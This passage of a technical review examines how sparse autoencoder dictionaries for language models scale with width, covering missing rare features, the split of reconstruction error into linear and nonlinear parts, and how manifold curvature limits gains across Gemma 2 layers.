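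Common concepts almost always had features, and very rare ones almost never did. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features:

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

This is about once in a million tokens for the smallest SAE and once in 12 million for the largest. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the three curves roughly lined up as a single S-shaped curve. The team observed this pattern in three dictionaries and did not fit a formula to it, so using it far beyond 12 million live features is an extrapolation.

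SAEs trained on a vision model's activations can also miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes one that had no feature for birds with purple underparts, which appear in very few of the photographs.

Templeton and colleagues give the example of a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. By their relation, a dictionary would need about a billion live features, about 85 times as many as their largest SAE has, to have an even chance of including it. If 65% of features still died, the dictionary would need a total width of about 2.9 billion for one layer.

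If a concept must appear some fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of features, so it would also rise 85-fold. Compute scales with width times training steps, so the new run would take about 7,000 times as much compute as the largest existing run, or about 2,500 times as much if no features were dead.

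Training for the lowest average loss doesn't give rare features this much data. The team found that as the compute budget grew, the optimal number of features increased somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps, much as in OpenAI's converged runs.

### Why the tail is so long

Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may explain the threshold. Under this law, the $n$-th most common concept occurs $1/n$ times as often as the most common one. Suppose a dictionary with $N$ live features holds the model's $N$ most common features, as in Michaud and colleagues' simple case. If the rarest of these occurs about once in $N$ tokens at every width, then the $n$-th most common feature must occur about once in $n$ tokens.

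Reaching concepts ten times as rare then takes ten times as many features. Each missing feature is very rare, but there are so many of them that they add up. The features ranked from 12 million to 120 million would together fire about

$$\sum_{n=N}^{10N}\frac{1}{n}\approx \ln 10\approx 2.3$$

times per token. The next tenfold step, to 1.2 billion, would add another 2.3. On this picture, an average token involves several features that the largest SAE lacks, and each tenfold widening recovers only as much as the one before.

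Other evidence gives different multiples. In Michaud and colleagues' simple case, GPT-4's width exponent of 0.16 at $k=32$ implies that frequencies fall as $n^{-1.16}$, so concepts ten times as rare need about 7 times as many features. They also measured how often features fire in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection for its Gemma 2 models, and found exponents of only 0.74 and 0.57. With these slower declines, concepts ten times as rare would need 22 and 57 times as many features. But a dictionary's features may not match the model's own one for one, so I don't put much weight on the higher figures.

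One reason for the mismatch is *feature splitting*, where a wider dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. The smallest Sonnet SAE had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. A wider dictionary would reach few new concepts if most of its extra width went into splitting, but the two larger Sonnet SAEs did gain some. Both had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

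Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more systematic reason to think that widening a dictionary finds new features. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an SAE recovers any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the feature directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. The larger SAEs had a similar number of broad features and more narrow ones.

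Features in these experiments also went missing for reasons other than width. Some broad features, such as one for words that start with "a", faded at middle widths and came back at larger ones. This effect disappeared when the team let more features fire in the narrower SAEs.

### Olah's "dark matter"

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the Sonnet paper, argued in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* that the missing features may far outnumber the known ones. The dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Olah put the existing dictionary at 13 million features, so the total would be over a billion.

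There could also be features for memorised passages of text, which might be numerous and fire extremely rarely. Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that has so far shown only the brightest stars, and called the features it can't resolve a kind of "dark matter". The term's use in interpretability comes from this comparison. Later researchers also applied it to measured reconstruction error, which can have causes other than unresolved features.

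Olah thought that features below some frequency might be impossible to find without a method that is orders of magnitude more efficient. Olah also noted that each rare feature would matter less because it occurs so seldom.

Templeton and colleagues thought they had quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with the existing method would take much more compute than training the model. However, they had no estimate of the total number of features and did not know how they would recognise a complete set.

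*Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests finding ways to run SAEs with less compute, for instance by using only part of a large dictionary on each input, or to train them on less data. Gradients, which show how each activation affects the model's output, might reduce the data needed by guiding the SAE towards features that matter. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, the resulting features looked about as good as ordinary ones, according to the April notes.

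Another approach is to change the training data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) further trained an SAE of 16,384 features for the small model Gemma 2B on 13.9 million tokens of physics-related text. At an L0 of 100, its features covered considerably more of the rare words in physics papers than those of an SAE further trained on general text. Both SAEs had the same width, so the improvement came from the data.

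The Sonnet team trained its SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so it couldn't tell whether a concept needs to be common in the SAE's data or in the model's for the SAE to learn it. The physics result suggests that the SAE's data matters, at least in part. A specialised dictionary could therefore be much narrower when researchers know the subject of a prompt in advance, but it won't find rare features in areas where nobody has thought to look.

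### A missing feature may not mean missing information

Olah's estimate counts a separate feature for every shop and street, and the borough test looks for a feature specific to each borough. But several general features can together represent the same information. Templeton and colleagues imagine a dictionary with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Together these would identify New York City without a feature specific to it.

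*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It trained a second SAE to rebuild the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary from only 2,304 more basic directions, using an average of four for each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy and "German". A narrower dictionary with those four features might capture much of what the Einstein feature does.

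Such combinations raise L0, since four features fire instead of one. They would also make an attribution graph harder to read, because the reader would have to infer from four general nodes that the model was representing Einstein. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which discusses the same example, says that a feature for Einstein may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

General features may also fail to distinguish specific concepts. A feature for London and one for local government would apply equally to every borough that lacks its own feature. Sonnet can tell these boroughs apart, so its activations presumably distinguish them somewhere, but the coverage test doesn't show whether the SAE's reconstruction preserves the difference. A more direct test would replace the residual stream with the reconstruction and ask the model about these boroughs.

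A second Anthropic note from July 2024, by Turner, Jermyn and Batson, gives mixed evidence. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to topics such as brain science, then checked whether the SAE feature named after the topic fired on the most relevant ones. The named feature mostly didn't fire, but other features often did, including one that responded close to the word "brain". This supports the idea that several features share a concept. The test also suggests that even when a concept has a named feature, as 60% of the boroughs do, that feature won't necessarily fire whenever the concept comes up.

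But even in combination, interpretable features could not account for all the clear examples. The feature that fired on the most passages about transport infrastructure, for example, was hard to interpret. The team thought that in the worst case the gaps might be a sign of dark matter, even on topics this broad.

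## Gemma 2 9B: what the remaining error is made of

The Sonnet study shows that features are missing, but not how much of the reconstruction error they account for. That share matters because a wider dictionary can add missing features but may not reduce error from other causes. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear regression to split the error into two parts. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, one part shrank as the dictionary widened and the other stayed about the same.

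### Linear and nonlinear error

For an activation $x$, the SAE's error is the vector $e(x)=x-\text{SAE}(x)$. Engels and colleagues looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts this error from $x$ itself (they also fitted a constant, left out here). The prediction $Bx$ is the *linear error*, and the rest, $e(x)-Bx$, is the *nonlinear error*. They then added the linear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the activation was still unexplained:

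$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \text{SAE}(x)+Bx\big)$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for.

Suppose a dictionary has no feature for French text. The error then includes the French direction, scaled by how strongly the activation represents French. A linear map can predict that strength from $x$ fairly well, so this error is mostly linear. Suppose instead that the dictionary has a French feature, but it fires only above a threshold of 1. A strength of 0.8 then leaves an error of 0.8, while a strength of 1.2 leaves none. No linear function of the strength follows this pattern, so some of the error is nonlinear even though the dictionary isn't missing a feature.

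The team ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the other 97,000. The 329 SAEs they examined came from two open collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

The linear map accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. The share fell as width or L0 rose. These percentages are averages over the vector's coordinates. Shi and colleagues point out that such an average can differ from the share of the total variance, because some coordinates vary much more than others.

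The linear error has a cosine similarity of around 0.5 with $x$, so it can't be fully explained by the SAEs making every activation a little too short. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, but if $B$ only corrected for this, the cosine similarity would be near 1.

The size of the error was easier to predict than the full error vector. A separate regression from $x$ to the error's squared length accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or activation length, did much worse in most layers.

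### What widening removes

Gemma Scope has its fullest range of widths, from 16,384 to about 1 million features, at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. At both layers, $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ was roughly constant across widths for a given L0, so nearly all of the improvement from widening the dictionary came from a reduction in linear error.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60, the fitted curve for the total error is

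$$\text{FVU}(n)\approx 0.186+2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

The width exponent of 0.317 is better than GPT-4's, and making the dictionary nine times wider halves the reducible part of the error. The error floor is close to the 0.19 that the GPT-4 law gives at the same sparsity, although the models and layers differ.

Engels and colleagues extended this curve to much wider SAEs and drew the nonlinear error as a horizontal line beneath it. The curve levels off above the line, so they expect some linear error to remain at any width. They attribute only the part of the linear error that shrinks with width to features the dictionary has not yet learned.

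The table gives rough estimates of this. The totals come from the fitted curve. The nonlinear column is based on the team's remark that the two kinds of error were about equal at 16,384 features, and on the assumption that the nonlinear part then stays constant.

| Width (one layer) | Total error | Features not yet learned | Other linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
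| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 1 billion | 0.19 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

On these figures, the nonlinear share of the total error grows from half at 16,384 features to about 70% at 1 million. Going from 1 million features to 1 billion would remove only about an eighth of the error. The "other linear error" column is the least reliable, because it would be zero if the nonlinear share at the smallest width were 60% instead of 50%.

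The extrapolation depends on the nonlinear error staying constant at widths nobody has tested. The evidence covers a 64-fold range at two layers. At four other layers, two in each Gemma model, $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ fell somewhat as width grew, though Gemma Scope has few SAEs there and the trend is uncertain. A slow decline could also be mistaken for a constant, as with OpenAI's random vectors. At their exponent of 0.04, the nonlinear error would drop by only 15% over the tested range, but by about half if the width grew to a trillion features.

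Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear error. This fits the threshold example, since an SAE that lets more features fire discards fewer weak ones. So the horizontal line is a limit for one level of sparsity, and researchers can lower it by accepting more features per token.

The breakdown also assumes that FVU is a fair measure of the error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in some models a single direction holds up to 99.9% of the variance, because a few activations are enormous. An SAE can get a low FVU by reconstructing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

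Leaving out the dominant direction raises the error of the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, which Engels and colleagues used, by only 2% to 5%. It roughly doubles the error of the newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, so comparing reported FVUs between the two Gemma collections would make the newer one look better than it is.

### Whether the two parts really differ

A regression will split almost any error into a predictable part and a remainder, so the split alone doesn't show that the parts have different causes. Engels and colleagues propose a model in which the dictionary has learned the $m$ most common features:

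$$e(x)=\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i+\text{Dense}(x)+\text{Introduced}(x)$$

The sum covers the missing features, each with a direction $y_i$ and a strength $w_i$. The dense term is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions. The introduced term is the SAE's error in rebuilding the features it has. The team hypothesizes that linear error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and that nonlinear error consists mostly of the introduced term.

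To check this on activations with known contents, they treated an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known features, as if they were activations. They passed these through the SAE again with some features deleted, adding random noise to the input to simulate dense structure and to the output to simulate introduced error. The regression's estimates of the two terms tracked the noise well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90.

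The method did not work on a different test set, made by summing random directions. The nonlinear error should have stayed constant as the team removed features, but it changed even with no noise. The successful test used features that an SAE had already learned, and the features it missed may not resemble them. The method will also count any introduced error that is predictable from $x$ as dense structure.

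Three further tests on real activations found differences between the parts, mostly modest ones:

- The team tried to predict the squared length of each part from $x$. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features with fairly steady strengths, each active feature adds a predictable amount to the squared length, and the regression should do well. It did noticeably worse on the nonlinear error than on the linear error.
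- They trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one 16,384-feature SAE. The new SAE left 59% of the variance unexplained on the nonlinear part and 54% on the linear part.
- Language-model explanations of the new SAEs' features were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear part.

These results support the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer learnable features, but the gap between 59% and 54% is small. A new SAE also left over half of the linear error unexplained, so linear error does not consist only of features that a wider dictionary would learn. Shi and colleagues note that nonlinear error need not consist only of nonlinear features. It is whatever one particular regression fails to predict, which could include curved features that a dictionary covers only piece by piece.

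The team replaced activations at layer 20 with the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy came back. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more for its size. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, and an explanation of the model needs to account for it.

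### Wide and narrow dictionaries struggle on the same tokens

If rare missing features caused most of the error, a wider dictionary should nearly eliminate the error on tokens whose missing features it gains and leave the error on other tokens unchanged. Engels and colleagues tested how well the errors of narrow SAEs predict those of wider ones. For each pair of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they multiplied the narrower SAE's squared error on every token by the same number and compared the result with the wider SAE's error.

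This crude forecast worked well, although it got worse as the gap in width increased. Tokens that were hard for a small SAE to reconstruct were mostly still hard for a large one. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error on individual tokens stayed mostly constant, so the flat average nonlinear error doesn't come from large changes that cancel out. Including the size of the narrow SAE's nonlinear error cut the forecasts' unexplained variance by up to 5%.

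Researchers could use this to estimate where a wide dictionary would fail before training it. If transcoders behave the same way, widening them would shrink the error nodes in an attribution graph, but the largest ones would stay on mostly the same tokens. A prompt that is hard to trace with a small dictionary would then probably still be among the hardest with a large one.

### Trying to reduce the nonlinear part

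An SAE's encoder chooses the active features in one quick step and may choose badly. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with *gradient pursuit*, a slower search that selects features and their strengths separately for each activation, and kept the dictionary and L0 the same. Total error fell by 3% to 5%, but $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ barely changed.

This is some evidence against the hypothesis that the SAE introduces the nonlinear error, since a better choice of features should have removed some of it. But gradient pursuit is greedy, so it may miss the best combination of features, and it cannot correct inaccurate directions in the dictionary. It is also limited to the same L0, so even the best combination might leave out weak features.

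Using information from earlier in the model helped more. The team used linear regression to predict the layer-20 SAE's error from SAE reconstructions of the earlier residual stream and of nearby attention and MLP outputs. These reconstructions accounted for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error.

The layer-20 SAE's reconstruction predicted 50% of the SAE's nonlinear error. Some of this predictability is expected, because the nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of the reconstruction.

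These results give some reason to expect lower error from cross-layer transcoders, which also draw on earlier layers. The gain in this experiment was small, but the team only fitted a regression to the outputs of separately trained SAEs. A cross-layer transcoder learns its features at all layers together, so it could do better than 10%. It could also do worse, because the regression allowed dense combinations of the earlier outputs, which a sparse dictionary may not be able to match.

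### Narrowing the text instead

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, kept the dictionaries the same size but trained them only on medical text. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 exam and research questions totaling 50 million tokens. At every level of L0, these SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while a Gemma Scope SAE's features on the same kind of text included ones for the words "often" and "get".

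The team then repeated the regressions on the 9B model. The medical SAEs' errors were smaller, and less of the error vector was linearly predictable. The missing-features account predicts this, because a dictionary of the same width has room for more of the relevant features when it has fewer topics to represent, which reduces the linear error.

The change in nonlinear error is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but they also report a higher $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ than Gemma Scope's, which they define as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. Taken literally, this means that the nonlinear error grew while the total error fell. Either way, narrowing the range of text seems to have had much the same effect as widening the dictionary, by removing linear error.

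The paper concludes that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features a domain requires. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a substantial error remained and nobody had a list of the domain's features. The experiment also raised L0 along with width, from 20 up to about 650, which made reconstruction much easier for the widest dictionaries.

### How much harm the errors do

In early 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 small seemed to show that SAE errors are unusually damaging. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. Some researchers called the errors "pathological". If they were right, an SAE with low reconstruction error could still seriously distort the model's predictions, and reducing the error further might not make the SAE more faithful.

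The dispute was about what counts as a fair random error. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a change in a direction the model rarely uses may barely affect its output. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel therefore generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the original activation towards them. But moving towards another activation also removes part of the original, and that removal has a large effect of its own.

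*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) corrected this with a baseline that adds the difference between two other activations. The paper confirmed that SAE errors do more damage than fully random perturbations of the same length. Against the new baseline, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, the SAE errors affected predictions nearly as much as the baseline did, though the match was poorer at some other layers.

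The errors therefore seem to have a typical effect for changes of their size, but that effect still matters. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of real features, some added and some removed. An SAE error does about as much damage as such a mixture, which would make sense if the error consists largely of features that the SAE missed or reconstructed inaccurately.

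Even the improved baseline may not be quite right. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that real activations are surrounded by a plateau, where small changes barely affect the output. Artificial activations built from SAE features lacked this plateau, even when they matched several statistical properties of real ones.

Plateaus also make it harder to infer the harm to predictions from the size of the error. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled SAE errors from zero to well beyond their normal length, the effect on predictions typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. A modest cut in error could therefore help a lot if it brings the reconstruction onto the plateau, but hardly at all if the reconstruction is already there.

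A little extra training can repair some of the damage without any extra width. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the usual way, but for the last 25 million tokens also trained them to preserve the model's predictions. This removed 20% to 50% of the increase in loss that the SAEs caused. Two kinds of small trained adapter gave similar improvements, and combining methods gave less than the sum of their separate gains, so they probably all correct the same mistake. Results on other tests of SAE quality were mixed.

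A lower reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the features predict behaviour better. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of features explain the model's behaviour when several features act together. It compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B, on tasks such as copying and subject–verb agreement. On individual prompts, FVU was almost unrelated to either of the paper's two measures of failure, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.03. Because the comparison covers only six SAEs at one site, it is weak evidence about what a large increase in width would do.

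The effect of error on a circuit also depends on where the error occurs. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on circuits built from SAE features. Deleting the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits, while deleting those at attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Transcoder errors occur at MLP outputs, so the residual-stream results on Gemma may overstate how much a circuit built from transcoders depends on its error nodes.

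## Gemma 2 layer by layer: why some activations resist wider dictionaries

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, widening the dictionary barely reduced the nonlinear error. Zaher and colleagues propose that this is because the activations lie on curved surfaces, which a sparse dictionary approximates with flat pieces. They refitted the width law at each of the 68 layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared the results with measurements of the activations' shape, which predicted quite well how much each layer gained from a wider dictionary. It is much less certain whether curvature also sets a limit that no width can overcome.

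### Curved surfaces and flat pieces

If you approximate a circle of radius 1 with four equal straight segments whose ends lie on the circle, the middle of each segment is 0.29 from the circle. With eight segments the gap is 0.08, and with sixteen it is 0.02, so each doubling cuts the gap to about a quarter.

A *manifold* is a smooth surface of any dimension. Its *intrinsic dimension* is how many numbers you need to specify a point on it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, even though it lies in a plane. *Curvature* is how quickly the manifold bends away from a flat piece laid against it.

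Higher intrinsic dimension makes refinement much more expensive. Halving the width of every piece takes twice as many pieces on a curve, 16 times as many on a four-dimensional manifold, and 65,536 times as many on a sixteen-dimensional one. The gap is proportional to the curvature $\kappa$ times the square of a piece's width, so with $m$ pieces on a $d$-dimensional manifold,

$$\text{squared error}\;\propto\;\kappa^2\,m^{-4/d}$$

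If the number of pieces grows in proportion to dictionary width, the width exponent is $4/d$, or 0.2 for a 20-dimensional manifold. This is only a rough guide, because an SAE can combine its features in far more ways than one piece per feature. Under this approximation, the manifold's dimension determines how fast the error falls as width grows, and its curvature multiplies the error at every width without creating a floor.

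Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature can also create a floor when few features are active. Any combination of $k$ features lies in a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions, but a $d$-dimensional manifold can curve into up to $d+d(d+1)/2$ directions as it starts to bend. The layers where they fitted floors have about 15 to 26 intrinsic dimensions, so the upper limit is 135 to 377 directions, far more than the 50 active features in their main comparison.

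A shortage of active features can make the error fall very slowly, but it can't produce a floor at unlimited width, where one feature per point would be enough. The paper therefore draws a more cautious conclusion than this argument: extra width reduces the error only slowly over the range researchers can train. It leaves open what happens at infinite width.

The circle is an easy case for an SAE because four features, two for each dimension of the plane, can reconstruct it exactly with at most two active at once. The segments better represent a curve that bends through more dimensions than there are active features.

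Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found such a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026). When a text has a fixed line width, the model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions. Ten features from a 10-million-feature dictionary cover this curve, each firing over a range of counts, with about two active at a time. The reconstruction follows the curve closely but has slight kinks near the feature directions.

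### Measuring the shape of each layer

Zaher and colleagues used 844 of the Gemma Scope SAEs, all trained on the residual stream. At most layers, these come in only two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the 2B model and about 16,000 and 131,000 for the 9B model. The SAEs at each width vary in L0, so the team interpolated between them to compare errors at an L0 of 50.

Two dictionary widths are too few to fit an error floor, so the team fitted a plain power law at each layer. The width exponent is therefore little more than the slope between two points, and it is too low if the error has a floor.

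The geometry measurements used 50,000 activations per layer, taken from different documents than the error measurements. The estimate of intrinsic dimension compares each activation's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second-nearest. On a high-dimensional manifold these two distances are nearly equal, because volume grows quickly with distance.

For each activation, the curvature measure compares a flat piece fitted to the 30 nearest neighbours with one fitted to the 200 nearest. Both should fit equally well if the manifold is flat, but if it is curved, the larger neighbourhood bends away from its piece, so a larger share of its variance lies off the piece. The measure is the increase in that share from the smaller neighbourhood to the larger.

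This measure of curvature may also pick up noise. Thirty neighbours span at most 30 directions, so a flat 20-dimensional piece will fit them fairly well however they are arranged, but it will fit 200 neighbours much less well. Flat data with noise in many directions could therefore appear curved. Noise is also hard for an SAE to reconstruct, so a correlation between measured curvature and SAE error could be due to either curvature or noise.

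### Error and exponent across the layers

The error rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle, dipped later and rose sharply at the very end. Allowing more active features lowered the error at every layer but did not change this pattern.

The width exponent started high, fell in the middle layers, and peaked again about five-sixths of the way through the model. There it was within about 0.03 of 0.181, the exponent OpenAI's law gives for GPT-4 at the same relative depth with 50 active features.

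However, the GPT-4 exponent comes from a fit that includes an error floor, while the Gemma exponents come from fits without one. A plain power law through the errors that the GPT-4 fit predicts at 16,000 and 131,000 features has an exponent of only about 0.10, compared with about 0.15 for Gemma. The gap is therefore closer to 0.05, with Gemma's error falling faster than GPT-4's. That would fit OpenAI's finding that larger models have worse exponents, although the SAEs and training set-ups also differ.

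The curvature measure alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent across the 9B model's layers ($R^2=0.93$). When the team predicted each layer from a fit to the others, $R^2$ was 0.87. For the 2B model, both values were 0.98. Intrinsic dimension also predicted the exponent well, with values of 0.81 and 0.74 on the 9B model.

Neighbouring layers are so similar that almost anything that changes smoothly with depth could predict a single held-out layer well. The team therefore held out about a quarter of the layers at a time, as one continuous block, and also dropped the layers on either side of the block from the fit. They compared predictions from geometry with those from curves that use only a layer's depth. A negative $R^2$ means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

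| Predictor of the width exponent | 2B, fit to all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, fit to all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (cubic curve) | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth (flexible spline) | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Curvature and dimension | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

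The geometric measures clearly predict unseen blocks better than the depth curves do. This is good evidence that they contain information beyond a layer's position, but the depth curves are a weak baseline, since polynomials and splines often predict poorly outside the range of their data. The spline also left only about 1% of the variance unexplained when fitted to all layers, and the geometric measures couldn't predict that remainder. Each model therefore provides one smooth profile to test the measures against, which is much less evidence than 26 or 42 independent layers would be.

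A formula fitted to the 2B model's curvature predicted the 9B model's exponents with an $R^2$ of 0.92. If this also works for other model families, researchers could estimate which layers of a large model will benefit least from wider dictionaries without first training any dictionaries on that model.

### Slow improvement or a higher floor

A low exponent can mean that the reducible error falls slowly or that the error has a high floor. The team could distinguish between these at six layers, which had the three or more usable widths needed to fit a floor. Three of those layers were in the 2B model. Across these three, the exponent fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. When the fit included a floor, all three exponents were between 0.38 and 0.40.

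The fit without a floor has an exponent of 0.12, so halving the total error takes a dictionary about 320 times as wide. The fit with a floor has an exponent of 0.39, so a dictionary about six times as wide halves the reducible error but leaves the floor unchanged. If the fits with a floor are right, curvature predicts the exponent in the fits without one mostly because more curved layers have higher floors.

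In both models, ranking the three layers by floor gave the same order as ranking them by curvature or by intrinsic dimension. Such a match would occur by chance one time in six for one model and one time in 36 for both. The authors call this evidence suggestive, which seems fair.

The fitted floors also depend on which data points the team left out. It removed 19 of 212, mostly at the two largest widths. Some were points where the error rose with width, which conflicts with any version of the law. But one filter could also remove a point because the error had started to fall faster, which would be evidence against a floor. That filter removed only 10 points, but each layer has so few widths that this could still affect the fitted floors.

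Undertraining could also flatten the curves, because the training budget for Gemma Scope's SAEs increased only fourfold, from 4 billion to 16 billion tokens, over a 64-fold range of widths. The paper therefore treats its exponents as describing this particular collection of SAEs.

### A test on artificial manifolds

In Gemma, curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Zaher and colleagues therefore generated 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They started with flat sheets of 4 to 16 dimensions and bent all but 13 of them by adding smooth waves in random directions. They chose the height of the waves independently of the sheet's dimension.

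They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features on each manifold, at five widths from 256 to 4,096, with the same stopping rule. The main analysis covers the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. With fewer dimensions, 32 active features are enough to follow the start of the bend, so the proposed limit doesn't apply.

| Share of variation explained ($R^2$) | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
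|---|---|---|---|
| How fast error fell with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at the largest width | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The error on the flat manifolds was below 0.00002, as expected, since two features per dimension can reconstruct a flat sheet exactly.

The experiment shows that curvature and dimension can each affect an SAE's error when nothing else changes. It also rules out uneven training budgets as the cause, at least for these manifolds. But it doesn't show that curvature creates a floor. The flat-piece formula also gives a more curved manifold a larger error at 4,096 features, even though the error in that formula goes to zero as the dictionary widens. The authors call the error at the largest width a stand-in for the floor and say it isn't an estimate of the error at infinite width.

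Real activations are also sums of many features, most of them rare, whereas each artificial dataset contained a single manifold. The test therefore can't show how much of Gemma's remaining error comes from curvature and how much from features missing from the dictionaries. It also used the known height of the waves instead of the curvature estimate, so it doesn't show whether that estimate picks up noise.

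### Spending features on common manifolds

Covering a common manifold with more and more features, which Michaud and colleagues call *tiling*, can crowd out rare features. They derive the condition for this by working out how a dictionary would best divide its entries.

The $i$-th most common feature again has frequency $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and spending $n_i$ of the dictionary's $n$ entries on it leaves a loss of $n_i^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ describes a manifold that keeps rewarding extra entries a little, however many it already has. Training should then find the allocation that minimises

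$$\sum_i p_i\,n_i^{-\beta}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i=n$$

At the best allocation, one more entry must reduce the loss by the same amount wherever it goes, or moving an entry would help. The reduction from one more entry is $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting this equal for all features gives

$$n_i\;\propto\;p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\propto\;i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

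The dictionary stops finding features at the rank $D$ where a feature would get only one entry. Since $n_D\approx1$, every more common feature gets $n_i\approx(D/i)^\gamma$ entries, and the total is

$$n\;\approx\;D^{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum grows as $D^{1-\gamma}$. The two powers combine to make $n$ proportional to $D$, so doubling the width doubles the number of features found.

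If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum levels off at a constant. The most common features then take a fixed share of the dictionary however wide it gets, and the number of features found grows only as

$$D\;\propto\;n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

Tiling therefore crowds out rare features when $\beta<\alpha$. The loss then falls as $n^{-\beta}$, whereas in the other case it falls as $n^{-\alpha}$.

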